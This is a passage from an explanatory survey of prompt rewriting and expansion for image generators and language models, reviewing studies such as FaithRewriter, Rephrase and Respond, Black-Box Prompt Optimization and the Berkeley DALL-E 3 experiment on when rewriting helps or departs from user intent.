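FaithRewriter scored highest with all three models, but with LLaMA it beat the unchanged prompts by only about one point. The two untrained rewriters in the LLaMA and Qwen columns scored lower than the unchanged prompts, although the paper's text reports that every rewriting method beat them. PromptEnhancer, which uses the same Hunyuan model, scored 68.59, so training on images helped in both systems.

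Liu and colleagues also added the parts of their method to the Hunyuan rewriter one at a time:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Text-only rewrites | 66.37 |
| Text-only rewrites that the model criticized and revised without an image | 66.52 |
| Prompts revised after examining the image | 68.14 |
| Only the revised prompts that passed all the checks | 69.61 |
| The same prompts, followed by DPO | 70.83 |

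The results strongly support the idea that the errors don't show in the text alone. When the model criticized its own writing without an image, the score hardly changed. Examining the image added nearly 2 points, and the checks and DPO each added a little over 1 point more.

Scores rose less on established benchmarks, from 0.87 to 0.89 on GenEval and from 88.32 to 90.34 on DPG-Bench. The team's own test targets the same six kinds of error as the training data, so the method probably does best there. On SpatialGenEval, an outside test of spatial prompts, the score rose from 63.09 to 70.83, with an especially large improvement on objects that partly hide one another.

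The finished rewriter needs no images when someone uses it, because the steps that take the most computation happen only when the training data is built. But unlike a rewriter in the loop described earlier, it gets no feedback on new mistakes it starts making during training.

### Can a rewriter avoid ever making things worse?

The Boogu Team (2026) argues in *Boogu-Image-0.1* that a rewriter should be a translator of the user's intent, not an enhancer. The team built an open image generator with a rewriter that reasons about each request. It thinks many other rewriters write too much and add details the user never wanted. It says a rewriter should leave a clear prompt essentially unchanged, and that under this principle rewriting "can only help and never hurt".

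Some of the team's examples are clearly translation, such as turning "Draw the result of 7 × 8" into a request for the number 56. The expansion of "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" is harder to classify. It specifies a navy chalkboard, three sections, a shopping cart and a rocket launch. The poster looks much better as a result, but most of its contents are guesses about what the user wanted.

For the principle to hold, the system must recognize which prompts to leave alone. Suppose that rewriting would improve 70 of 100 images by 10 points each and worsen the other 30 by 8 points each. If the system always rewrites, the average gain is 4.6 points. If it leaves 20 of those 30 prompts unchanged, but also mistakenly leaves 10 of the other 70 unchanged, the average gain rises to 5.2 points. Ten users still get a worse image because of the rewriting.

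Averages can't show that a rewriter never hurts, and the team's own measure is an average:

$$S=\frac{N_{\mathrm{win}}+N_{\mathrm{tie}}}{N_{\mathrm{lose}}+N_{\mathrm{tie}}}$$

The score *S* is the number of wins plus ties divided by the number of losses plus ties, where a win means that people preferred the image made with the rewriter. With 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses, *S* is 1.4, which counts as an advantage even though 30 images got worse. The team found that stronger reasoning models generally gave higher scores. For unsafe requests the score was below 1, because the rewriter deliberately changes what the user asked for.

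Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *APE*, provide a good test of whether a strong language model knows when to hold back. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose which aspects of a prompt to develop, rewrite each one and combine the results. They then compared the images with those from unchanged prompts on UniGenBench, which has short and long versions of its prompts:

| Generator | Short, unchanged | Short, rewritten | Long, unchanged | Long, rewritten |
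|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.749 | 0.867 | 0.887 | 0.876 |
| Z-Image-turbo | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.817 | 0.767 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B | 0.749 | 0.826 | 0.846 | 0.839 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 0.806 | 0.855 | 0.879 | 0.870 |

Rewriting raised scores on short prompts and lowered them on long ones for all four generators. Most of the losses were small, but any loss violates the Boogu principle. A weaker rewriter can lower scores far more. When Qwen3-4B, without special training, rewrote prompts for FLUX.2-klein-9B, the score on short prompts fell from 0.806 to 0.478.

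Training on images fixed most of this. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a set of rewriters based on Qwen3-4B beat the unchanged prompts in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was long prompts for FLUX.2-klein-9B, where the rewritten prompts scored 0.864 and the unchanged ones 0.879.

Length is a crude guide to whether a prompt needs rewriting. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, distinguish prompts that only need more detail from those whose content the system must infer. For example, "a cherry tree in winter" implies bare branches, but a generator may draw blossoms. Rewriting raised the share of requirements met from 69.3% to 72.1% for prompts that only needed detail, and from 37.7% to 50.8% for those that required inference. A system that could recognize when a prompt requires inference could therefore identify where rewriting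 is likely to help most.

Some systems let the rewriter leave a prompt unchanged. For image editing, Huang and colleagues include a step that can pass on a simple instruction as written. *RAISE* (2026) requires its rewriter to return the current prompt if the prompt needs no adjustment. The rewriter still has to judge correctly when that is the case.

The Boogu Team also argues that each generator needs its own rewriter, because generators learn from captions in different styles. That is reasonable in principle, but FaithRewriter's prompts raised Gemini's scores by 12 to 13 points on each of three generators, so good rewriting seems to transfer fairly well, at least among recent models.

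### Revising after seeing the image

A rewriter that works only before generation can't tell whether its prompt succeeded. A revision loop can, because it examines the image and tries again if necessary. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Navigator*, trained a model to choose among three actions after each image:

- stop, if the image is good enough
- refine, by editing the current image
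- regenerate, by starting again from a revised prompt

A separate reviewer model scores and criticizes each image. The system makes at most three images and returns the one with the highest score.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers tried both refining and regenerating at each step. Regenerating gave the better result 47% of the time, refining 39%, and the rest were ties, so a system that always uses the same method will often get the worse result.

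They trained the model with a reward for the whole sequence of images:

$$R=P+0.25\,F-0.025\,E+0.1\,C$$

*P* is the score of the best image, *F* is the score of the final image, *E* is the share of available extra attempts the system used, and *C* is a score for correctly formatted instructions. Suppose three images score 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. Leaving out the formatting term, the reward is 0.9 + 0.175 − 0.025 = 1.05. If the system had stopped after the second image, the reward would have been about 1.11, so training favors stopping while the result is good.

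The system learned this restraint through training. On GenEval's simple prompts, the loop did worse than generating a single image directly, both without training and with only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning corrected this. So extra attempts don't guarantee a better result either, even for a system that sees its own images.

On harder prompts, accuracy on T2I-ReasonBench, which tests reasoning, rose from 57.7% for the generator alone to 79.1%, and the WISE score rose from 0.61 to 0.90. The result didn't depend on one reviewer, since accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 80.4% when the researchers substituted four others. But a reviewer can judge what the user wanted only from the prompt, so the loop can't correct a misunderstanding of something the user left unsaid.

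The main drawback is the added time. In a speed test, the full system took 52.5 seconds per image and reached 77.4% accuracy. The model's written reasoning took up about 60% of the added time. A version trained to act without this reasoning took 21.7 seconds and reached 76.0%, which looks like the better choice for most users.

*One Rewrite to Fix Them All?* (2026) describes a shorter loop, in which the system examines the first image, combines all the corrections into one new prompt and generates once more. In one example, a user wanted vines in the shape of the words "knowledge is power". The first image scored 0 and the second 0.83.

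Rewriting the prompt once before generation takes even less computation, but it still adds a delay. In tests by Abdulrahman and colleagues, a rewriter with 32 billion parameters made the whole process take 1.64 times as long. They then trained the generator's text encoder so that the user's prompt alone would guide each step of noise removal in much the same way as the expanded prompt. This removed almost all of the delay. The trained encoder matched the rewriter on prompts that only needed detail, but kept just 41% of the rewriter's gain on prompts that required inference. It also produces no expanded prompt, so people can only find out what the system added by looking at the images.

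## Expanding requests before a language model writes text

Language models that write text are trained on many short requests, because developers use conversations in which people type short questions to chatbots. The caption mismatch that makes expansion useful for image generators is therefore weak or absent. If rewriting a text request helps, it must help in another way, perhaps by resolving an ambiguity, stating the format and standard the user wants, or doing part of the reasoning before the answer begins.

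A rewriter also has to invent less for text than for images. A picture of a dog must show some breed, but a piece of writing can leave such details open or cover several possibilities. However, text requests often include material to work on, such as an article to summarize, which a rewriter can damage by rewording.

### Restating the question before answering it

In the simplest method, the same model expands the question and answers it. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rephrase and Respond* by adding one instruction to each question: "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond."

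When asked whether Barack Obama was born on an "even day", GPT-4 answered no. It gave his birthday as August 4, 1961, and called this "an even date but an odd day". When also instructed to restate the question, GPT-4 asked whether his birthday fell on an even-numbered day of the month, gave the same date and answered yes. The first answer was wrong because GPT-4 had misunderstood "even day", not because it had the wrong date.

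The researchers tested ten tasks, with these results among others:

| Task | Original question | With rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Was this person born on an even day? | 54.29% | 93.33% |
| Was this person born in an even month? | 58.10% | 83.96% |
| Commonsense questions | 84.09% | 85.45% |
| Is the coin still heads up after these flips? | 74.55% | 99.09% |
| Join the last letters of four names | 21.36% | 86.82% |
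| Average of all ten tasks | 64.95% | 89.77% |

Four other wordings of the instruction gave averages between 87% and 89%, so the exact phrase matters little.

Some of the improvement probably comes from reasoning that GPT-4 did while it restated the question, because ambiguity can't explain all of it. The task with the largest gain, joining the last letters of four names, is unambiguous. In the coin task, GPT-4's restatement traced each flip and included the fact that two flips return the coin to its starting side, which is most of the answer.

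The average is also weak evidence about ordinary requests, because Deng and colleagues included several tasks that GPT-4 had done badly on in earlier work. On commonsense questions, which were already clear, the gain was just over one point.

In a second version, one model restates the question and another answers it, given both the original and the restatement. When GPT-4 restated questions for Vicuna, a much weaker open model, Vicuna scored roughly 4 to 5 points higher on most tasks than with its own restatements.

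Weaker models sometimes changed a question's meaning. One question said that yesterday was April 30, 2021, and asked for tomorrow's date, which is May 2. Vicuna's version began "If today is April 30, 2021", which makes the answer May 1. Another question asked whether Abraham Lincoln was born in an even month, and GPT-3.5 rewrote it to ask whether the month had an even number of days. The answer to both is yes, because Lincoln was born in February 1809, which had 28 days, but the answers would differ for someone born in August, the eighth month, which has 31.

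### A rewriter trained on preferred answers

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, trained a separate rewriter to put requests into a form that leads other models to better answers:

1. They collected about 14,000 prompts, each with two responses, one of which a person or an AI system had preferred.
2. ChatGPT compared the two responses and rewrote the prompt so that it would lead to something like the preferred one.
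3. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 2 7B, to turn the original prompts into the rewritten ones.

The finished rewriter needs only the user's prompt and can rewrite it for any language model. It expanded "Tell Me About Harry Potter" into a request for a detailed overview of the franchise, including its origins, main characters, magical world and themes. This is a reasonable guess when nothing is known about the user, but it would be a poor one for a parent wondering whether the books suit a six-year-old.

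To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4 compare answers to the original and rewritten prompts on four test sets. They subtracted the rewritten prompts' percentage of losses from their percentage of wins and averaged the results. The rewritten prompts led by 22.0 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10.1 for GPT-4 and 8.8 for Claude 2. Most of the lead for GPT-4 came from one test set, where the rewritten prompts won 51% of comparisons and lost 23%. On the other three, they led by 2 to 6 points.

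When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the prompts without training on preferences, its lead fell from 22.0 to 4.6 points, and on one test set it lost more often than it won.

However, the judge's instructions may favor the rewriter. They listed depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider, though they also ruled out length as a factor. Since the rewriter often adds requests for detail, some of its wins may reflect the judge's criteria more than the user's preferences.

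Cheng and colleagues also published several failures:

- "Write a short essay on the WW2" became a request for a "detailed and informative" essay on events, battles, causes, consequences and the nations involved.
- "Open up a discussion about a given topic" became a request to discuss the future of artificial intelligence.
- A request for five facts about dolphins from a supplied text lost the text.

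The researchers traced the essay error to training examples whose preferred response ignored a limit in the original prompt. If raters liked a long answer when the prompt asked for a short one, the rewriter could learn to ignore the word "short".

Repeated rewriting can also narrow a request. The researchers took a prompt asking what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code and ran it through the rewriter five times. The second pass added the Holocaust, and the third asked for a detailed analysis of casualties and a longer war. The win rate across the test set rose through the fourth pass and fell slightly on the fifth, so scores mostly improved while this question became more specific than the one the user had asked.

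### Turning a brief request into a research specification

Rewriting makes more sense when a mistake wastes a lot of time. According to OpenAI's guide to its deep research models, which search many sources and write a report, a task can take tens of minutes. If the model misinterprets a request, the user may not find out until the report arrives.

The guide describes three steps in ChatGPT. One model asks the user about preferences, goals or limits. A model then combines the original request and the answers into a detailed prompt, and the research model works from that prompt. Developers who call the research models directly have to add the first two steps themselves, because these models start work without asking for missing information. The Decoder's *OpenAI is teaching developers how to build deep research agents* describes a similar example from OpenAI, in which the system first checks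 whether a query needs clarification.

OpenAI gives developers sample instructions for the rewriter. They are much stricter about invention than the ones it published for DALL-E 3:

- Include every detail the user gave.
- If the report needs a detail that the user left out, say that it is open.
- Do not invent missing details.
- Write in the first person, as if the user were speaking.

Suppose a user asks for research on surfboards and says they are a beginner who surfs in cold water. A rewriter that followed these rules might produce, "I'm a beginner and I surf in cold water. I haven't set a budget, so include boards at any price. Compare them in a table." A rewriter with the 2023 image instructions would probably have added a price and a beach that the user hadn't mentioned.

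The rules still require the rewriter to add instructions the user didn't give, such as including tables where they would help, using headings for a report or plan, and preferring official product sites to sites that collect links and reviews. Someone who distrusts manufacturers' claims might want the opposite of that last preference. OpenAI gives no measurements of how much the rewriting improves the reports.

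### Prompt improvers for developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers tools that rewrite a prompt and return it to the user. Its *Generate better prompts in the developer console* (2024) describes a prompt generator that turns a task description into a prompt template, a reusable prompt with gaps for new data. In November 2024, Anthropic added a prompt improver for templates that developers had already written.

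Imagine a shop whose template says "Sort this email into refund, delivery or other", and whose results are unreliable when a customer wants a refund for a late delivery. The developer gives the improver the template, a note about this problem and perhaps some sample emails with the right labels. According to Anthropic's documentation, the tool then works in four steps:

1. It finds any examples in the template.
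2. It drafts a new version with clear sections and tags that mark where each part begins and ends.
3. It adds instructions for reasoning through the task.
4. It updates the examples to match.

For the shop, the new template might have Claude identify what the customer wants before choosing a label. The developer can read it, delete what seems wrong and try it on old emails. Testing matters because the tool didn't check its results against benchmarks, as The Decoder's *Anthropic adds Claude-powered prompt optimizer to its AI development console* reported at launch. Anthropic also built an experimental API that returns the improved prompt as text, for companies that make their own prompt-writing tools.

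Asking developers to approve a template before use works well here because they check it once and may then use it on thousands of emails. A chatbot user would have to make the same effort for a single email.

### Does rewriting still help models that reason first?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may already do what a rewriter would do. There is little direct evidence on this, because most relevant work from 2025 and 2026 covers either simpler prompt changes or models that don't reason first.

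Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) ran the closest test of restating a request in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They sent each prompt twice in a row. A language model processes text in order, so it processes the beginning of a prompt without any information about the end. When it reaches the second copy, it can process every word with the whole request available.

When models didn't reason first, repeating the request improved results significantly in 47 of 70 tests and never made them significantly worse. Padding prompts to the same length with periods did not help, so length alone wasn't the cause. When the researchers asked models to think step by step, repetition improved results in only 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in one and made no clear difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the request. Restating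 a question may therefore help little when models reason first. But repetition adds no information, so these results don't show whether a more detailed prompt would help.

Older prompting techniques also seem to help stronger models less. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that worked examples and step-by-step instructions gave GPT-4o small or negative gains on coding tasks. DeepSeek reported that worked examples consistently made its reasoning model R1 worse, according to a review of earlier work in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026). But in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), extra reasoning instructions helped GPT-5-Thinking on a planning puzzle, though they hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models are at least a year old.

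Reasoning doesn't supply information that only the user has. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three writing and coding tasks, left some out of each prompt and checked whether models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure for o3-mini, a reasoning model, was only a little higher, at 44.7%.

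The kind of requirement made a bigger difference. Models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular situations, such as warning a traveler about the weather. A rewriter that adds standard formatting instructions is therefore often adding what the model would do anyway. Adding every possible requirement can also hurt, because accuracy could fall by 19% as the list grew. Yang and colleagues got better results from a method that chose which requirements to state, and its prompts were 43% shorter.

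Rewriting may be more useful in long conversations, where the user has scattered information across many messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's reasoning mode did not meaningfully improve results when a user's wishes changed during a conversation. A rewriter could collect the current wishes in one place. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations and found that rewriting with GPT-4o won 83% of comparisons in conversations of at least five turns and 78% in shorter ones.

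Those win rates probably overstate the benefit. The researchers selected prompts whose answers had left users dissatisfied, and they compared the new answers with the ones in the old chat logs. GPT-4o wrote the new answers, so some of the wins came from using a different chatbot. GPT-4o also judged the answers, and its verdicts were far more extreme than people's.

Human raters in the study compared 100 rewritten prompts with the originals and found that 74% strongly kept the user's intent, 21% kept it somewhat and 5% did worse. Most rewrites that kept the intent only improved the structure or made the prompt more concise. In software requests, those that lost it were often attempts to make the prompt more specific. In one case, the rewriter assumed that the user had Excel 2016.

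### When a short note becomes a legal complaint

Suppose a user types "Write a short note to my landlord about the heating" and a rewriter produces this:

> Write a formal letter to a landlord about a heating failure. Describe the history of the problem, cite the landlord's legal duty to keep the property habitable, set a deadline for repairs and explain what action the tenant will take otherwise.

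The language model follows these instructions well and writes a page with a 14-day deadline and a threat of legal action, even though the user only wanted to ask how to set the timer.

The rewriter made three changes. It dropped "short", as the rewriter trained by Cheng and colleagues did with the essay. It replaced "my landlord", who may be on friendly terms with the user, with a generic landlord. It also changed "about the heating" to a heating failure, probably the most common reason to write to a landlord about heating, so the language model had to invent a history for a problem that never existed.

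In this case the user would notice the mistake, because the letter is about the wrong thing. If the heating really had failed, the mistake would be harder to see, because every sentence would be relevant and the only fault would be a tone much more hostile than the user intended. An unwanted object in a picture, such as a koala, is often obvious at a glance, but tone is spread across a whole letter, which the user has to read line by line.

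People who ask for help with a letter may also be unsure how such letters should sound. They could take the legal language as a sign that the system knows the proper form, and send the letter. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Ordinary users see only one answer, but even the raters in the study by Sarkar and colleagues, who compared two side by side, found them equally good in 23% of cases, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge.

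One safeguard is to limit how far a rewrite can go. *POaaS* (2026) describes a rewriter for small models that run on phones and similar devices. It leaves a prompt alone if the prompt already seems good, and otherwise accepts a rewrite *x′* of prompt *x* only within two limits:

$$1-\mathrm{sim}(x,x')\le\delta,\qquad \frac{\mathrm{len}(x')}{\mathrm{len}(x)}\le\rho_{\max}$$

The first limit restricts how much the wording can change, and the second restricts how much longer the prompt can get. (Leaving good prompts alone matters in search too, where *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting lowered result quality by 9.0% for well-written queries and raised it by 5.1% for poor ones.)

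The landlord rewrite is almost five times as long as the original, so a limit of three times the original length would block it. But "Write a formal complaint to my landlord about the heating" is only 12% longer than the original and shares most of its words, so it could pass both limits and still produce the wrong letter.

Giving the language model the user's original words would help more. The two-model version of Rephrase and Respond passes on the original question along with the restatement, so the prompt would still include "short note". OpenAI's research instructions would also require the rewriter to keep "short" and to leave the tone and the reason for writing unspecified. The system could then write something neutral or ask the user what the note is for.

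## Whether the result is what the user asked for

The landlord letter followed its expanded prompt closely but wasn't what the user asked for. The same thing happens with images, so saying that an image "matches the prompt" means little unless it's clear whether the judge compared it with the user's original request or the expanded prompt.

### Three things an image can match

An image can match the expanded prompt, the words the user typed, or what the user had in mind. Suppose a user types "a dog on a beach" because they want a birthday card for a friend who owns an elderly gray terrier. The rewriter describes a golden retriever leaping through the waves at sunset, and the generator draws exactly that. The image matches both the expanded prompt and the user's words, but it doesn't show a dog like the friend's, which is what the user had in mind.

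A user's words are usually the best evidence of what they want, but sometimes they are wrong and a system has to depart from them. Someone who types "a desert with cream and cherries" almost certainly wants a dessert, so correcting the spelling would serve them better than generating sand dunes with cherries on top.

Tests differ in what they compare the image with. The people who compared DALL-E 3 with its rivals saw the expanded prompt, so their votes don't evaluate the rewriter. Most automatic benchmarks compare the image with the original request. Testing whether an image matches what someone intended requires a person with an intention, or a substitute such as a target picture that participants try to reproduce.

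### How a result can depart from a request

Take the request "a photo of two old chairs in a room":

| Departure | What the system does | What the user might think |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless filling-in | Makes the chairs wooden | Nothing, since chairs have to be made of something |
| Unwanted addition | Puts a sleeping cat on one chair | The picture is now about the cat |
| Substitution | Turns the chairs into velvet armchairs | These aren't the kitchen chairs I meant |
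| Omission | Drops "old", so the chairs look new | The point of the picture has gone |
| Change of tone or style | Adds golden light and a cozy mood | The room was supposed to look abandoned |

Filling-in specifies a detail that the picture must show in some form, while addition introduces something the picture could have left out. Any photo of a chair shows some material, but it needn't contain a cat. Filling-in is harmless only if the user doesn't mind the choice, and someone who sells metal chairs would object to a wooden one.

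Automatic tests catch some of these departures much better than others. A test built from the user's words should detect the omission by checking whether the chairs look old. But like the DrawBench test of DALL-E 3, it would not check for additions such as the cat, and it would probably miss the change of mood too.

### The Berkeley experiment

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports the best-known test of prompt rewriting when the user has a specific result in mind. In December 2023, Jahani, Manning and colleagues showed each participant a target image and asked them to reproduce it by writing prompts. They analyzed 18,560 prompts from 1,893 people.

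Each participant got one of 15 targets, drawn from business and marketing, graphic design, and architectural photography. They had up to 25 minutes and had to submit at least 10 prompts. Everyone who finished earned $4, and those whose best image ranked in the top 20% earned another $8. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three systems, without telling them which:

- DALL-E 2
- DALL-E 3, with a hidden instruction to leave the user's prompt unchanged
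- DALL-E 3, with GPT-4's usual rewriting

No one knew that a language model might alter their prompt.

The researchers scored each prompt by generating 10 images from it and averaging their similarity to the target image. They calculated similarity the same way as a CLIP score, but between two images, so the calculation uses neither the user's words nor the expanded prompt. The results held when the team used DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that agrees more closely with human judgment.

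| System and prompts | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, prompts left unchanged | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3, given the prompts people had written for DALL-E 2 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3, prompts rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.0069 |

Rewriting removed 0.0095 of DALL-E 3's 0.0164 advantage over DALL-E 2, or 58% (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). The Decoder's summary misread this as a loss of almost 58% of image quality. People with the rewriter still did better than people with DALL-E 2. DALL-E 3's full advantage was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations, and rewriting removed roughly 0.11 of that.

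The middle row of the table comes from a second analysis, in which the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. About half of DALL-E 3's advantage came from the better generator alone, and the other half came from people adapting their prompts to it. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of DALL-E 2 users, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably added description. When the researchers gave these longer prompts to DALL-E 2, they found no clear benefit.

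The loss from rewriting was therefore slightly larger than the gain from people learning to write for the better model. Jahani and colleagues inspected the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added extraneous details or subtly changed the meaning. Rewriting may also have made learning harder, because a person who changes one word to see what happens can't learn much if a hidden rewriter changes the rest of the description at the same time.

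### What a fixed target can and can't show

The task penalizes invented details by design. The rewriter cannot see the target, so any detail it adds will match only by luck. If the target shows a chair against a white wall, adding a window can only lower the score, whereas with an open-ended request the same window might improve the picture. Participants also had the target in front of them and a financial incentive to describe it carefully. Many people who type "a chair" have no particular chair in mind and no patience for ten attempts.

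The system treated every prompt separately, so GPT-4 couldn't use earlier attempts to work out what the person wanted, as it could in a ChatGPT conversation. That probably made rewriting look worse. But the instruction to leave prompts alone didn't always work, so some prompts in the "unchanged" group were rewritten too, which probably made the measured loss too small.

The experiment is good evidence that hidden rewriting hinders people who know exactly what they want and can describe it. It doesn't show how common such people are, and the 58% figure is for one rewriter and one generator from 2023.

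A more recent test also used hidden targets, though it isn't a replication. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, had a language model play the user, with a detailed design prompt as its private brief. The generator, FLUX.1-schnell, started from a much shorter request. The researchers then measured how closely its images resembled ones made from the full brief:

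| Design task | Short request | Automatic rewriting | Rewriting after questions to the simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 tasks | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.613 |
| Interior design | 0.362 | 0.619 | 0.671 |
| Logos | 0.396 | 0.567 | 0.631 |
| Paintings | 0.386 | 0.372 | 0.456 |

Here rewriting helped a little overall. The result probably differs from Berkeley's because these requests were short and nobody had refined them over ten attempts. For interiors, rewriting without asking any questions produced more than 80% of the gain that came from asking them, but for paintings it produced no gain. Perhaps a language model can often guess what belongs in an attractive living room but not which painting someone has in mind, though there were too few tasks of each kind to confirm this.

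### Variety and sameness

A user with no definite picture in mind may welcome an image that differs from their first idea. They may still want a range of images to choose from, and a rewriter can widen or narrow that range.

In *Prompt Expansion for Adaptive Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Datta, Ku and other Google researchers trained a model to turn one short query into a set of different expanded prompts, to produce a wider range of images. Human evaluators rated the resulting images as more varied and more attractive than those from the comparison methods.

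Later work gives numbers for both effects. It uses the Vendi Score, which *TIPO* (2024), a study of another rewriter, also uses to measure variety. The calculation starts from a table of how similar each pair of images is. The eigenvalues of that table, divided by the number of images, give a set of values $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, and the score is:

$$V=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

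The result is roughly the number of distinct images in the set. A set of identical images scores 1, however many there are, and a set of six completely different images scores 6. Two images with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75.

*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* applies this score to prompts of 250 to 450 words that a language model had written. These resemble very long expanded prompts. The study compares images from the unchanged prompts with images made after Google's method had expanded them further. A separate model answered questions about whether each image showed what the original prompt described:

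| Generator | Variety, unchanged | Variety, expanded | Match, unchanged | Match, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.92 | 4.19 | 76.2 | 38.1 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 1.71 | 4.49 | 83.9 | 37.8 |
| CogView4 | 1.50 | 3.85 | 80.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 1.32 | 4.09 | 86.6 | 42.4 |

With a single long prompt, every generator produced the equivalent of fewer than two distinct images. Critics of rewriting worry about this sameness, which was worst in Qwen-Image, the generator that followed the prompts best.

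Expansion more than doubled the variety of the images but roughly halved their match with the prompt, so much of the new variety came from images that no longer showed what the prompt described. The Vendi Score measures variety without checking whether the images fit the prompt, so a dog, a bus and a teapot would score very well as three responses to "a dog". The test also disadvantages Google's method, which its developers built for short queries, and provides little evidence of how the method handles them.

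Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025), in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, tested generators on several datasets. They too found that more complex prompts reduced the variety of images per prompt. But prompt expansion gave the most varied and most attractive images of all the methods they tried for increasing variety without retraining the generator. These images were more varied than real photographs, partly because some were unlike anything in the real data.

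Zhang and colleagues argue that general prompts are harder for diffusion models than specific ones because the models don't learn how likely each possible subject is. Responding well to "a dog" requires information about how common each kind of dog is, as well as what each one looks like. A language model can supply these likelihoods by writing "beagle" in some expanded prompts and "poodle" in others.

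As in the earlier dog breed example, expansion narrows the range of results if the system reuses one description and can widen it if the descriptions vary. A user who receives a single picture can't see either effect. A golden retriever looks like a reasonable response to "a dog", even if everyone else who typed those words got one too.

Turning the rewriter off doesn't guarantee variety either. *GRADE* (2024) measured 12 generators at their standard settings and found low variety in all 12. Depending on the generator, 76% to 90% of the features it tracked across several prompts had at least one default value that dominated the images. Larger models tended to produce less varied images.

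Some researchers try to correct the sameness directly. *POET* (2025) generates ten images from the user's prompt and looks for what they have in common, such as similar people or backgrounds. It finds these shared features by adjusting a copy of the prompt until the copy matches the whole set as closely as possible, as measured by CLIP. It then expands the original prompt to vary those features. This seems better than varying details at random, because it targets details that the user didn't specify but the generator keeps repeating.

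### When a system should guess

The case for expansion is that most people want a good picture and can't or won't write a long description. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) surveyed 143 regular users of image generators for *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* and found that 83% were at least occasionally frustrated by how many times they had to revise a prompt. A rewriter that gets an acceptable result on the first attempt saves them that work. Many people also decide what they want only when they see it, so a detail the rewriter invents can give them something to react to.

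The argument against prompt expansion is that it replaces the user's intention without checking what that was. In the same survey, 60% of respondents reported at least occasional frustration with incorrect assumptions. Users who can't see the expanded prompt also can't tell whether their own wording, the rewriter or the generator caused the problem, so they may try to fix the wrong thing next.

These arguments mostly concern different users, and a system usually can't tell which kind it is serving. It can compare the cost of guessing with the cost of asking. Let *p* be the chance that a guess is wrong in a way the user minds, *L* the time lost if it is, and *q* the time it takes to answer a question. Asking is then worthwhile when:

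$$p\,L>q$$

Suppose making a new picture takes a minute and answering a question takes 10 seconds. If the system's choice of breed would bother 30% of users, guessing adds an average of 18 seconds, so the system should ask. If its choice of collar color would bother 5%, guessing adds only 3 seconds, so it should pick a color. This is why it makes sense for ChatGPT to ask questions before a research task that takes tens of minutes but to draw a dog right away.

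The calculation leaves out cases where the user never notices the error, and it counts only the user's time. Someone who thinks people should make their own choices would ask the user more often.

OpenAI's published norms tend to support that view. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI intends the models behind its products to behave, and those would include a language model that rewrites image requests. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users because the company values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". OpenAI calls this a chain of command, and wants models to follow it even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

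Applied to rewriting, this would count against dropping "old" from the chairs, because the user asked for old ones. It doesn't settle whether the rewriter should add the cat. The user said nothing about cats, but a developer may have told the rewriter to make every scene lively, which is also an instruction in the chain.

### Leaving prompts alone, showing the rewrite and offering alternatives

The simplest remedy is to leave detailed prompts unchanged. The evidence for this is fairly consistent: expanding long prompts further halved their match with the images, and in tests by Huang and colleagues, even a strong rewriter slightly lowered scores on long prompts. But this remedy doesn't help the person with the terrier, whose prompt was short.

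Another remedy is to show the user the rewrite for approval. *PromptCharm* (2024) describes a tool that rewrites a prompt with Promptist and then lets the user edit it, see which words influenced which parts of the image, and repaint areas they dislike. In a study, 12 participants rated how well the images matched their expectations. The median rating was 6 out of 7 with PromptCharm, 5 with Promptist alone, and 4.5 with a basic tool. The study was small, and the higher rating may be due to the tool's other features rather than the editable rewrite.

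Approval also depends on people reading what they approve. Wen and colleagues' system keeps a list of the user's requirements on screen, and the user can change it before each image is generated. One participant said the list showed that the system had understood them. But only 13% of all actions in the study were adding or changing a requirement by hand. A short list of labeled choices is probably easier to check than a paragraph, but it can still omit an important detail.

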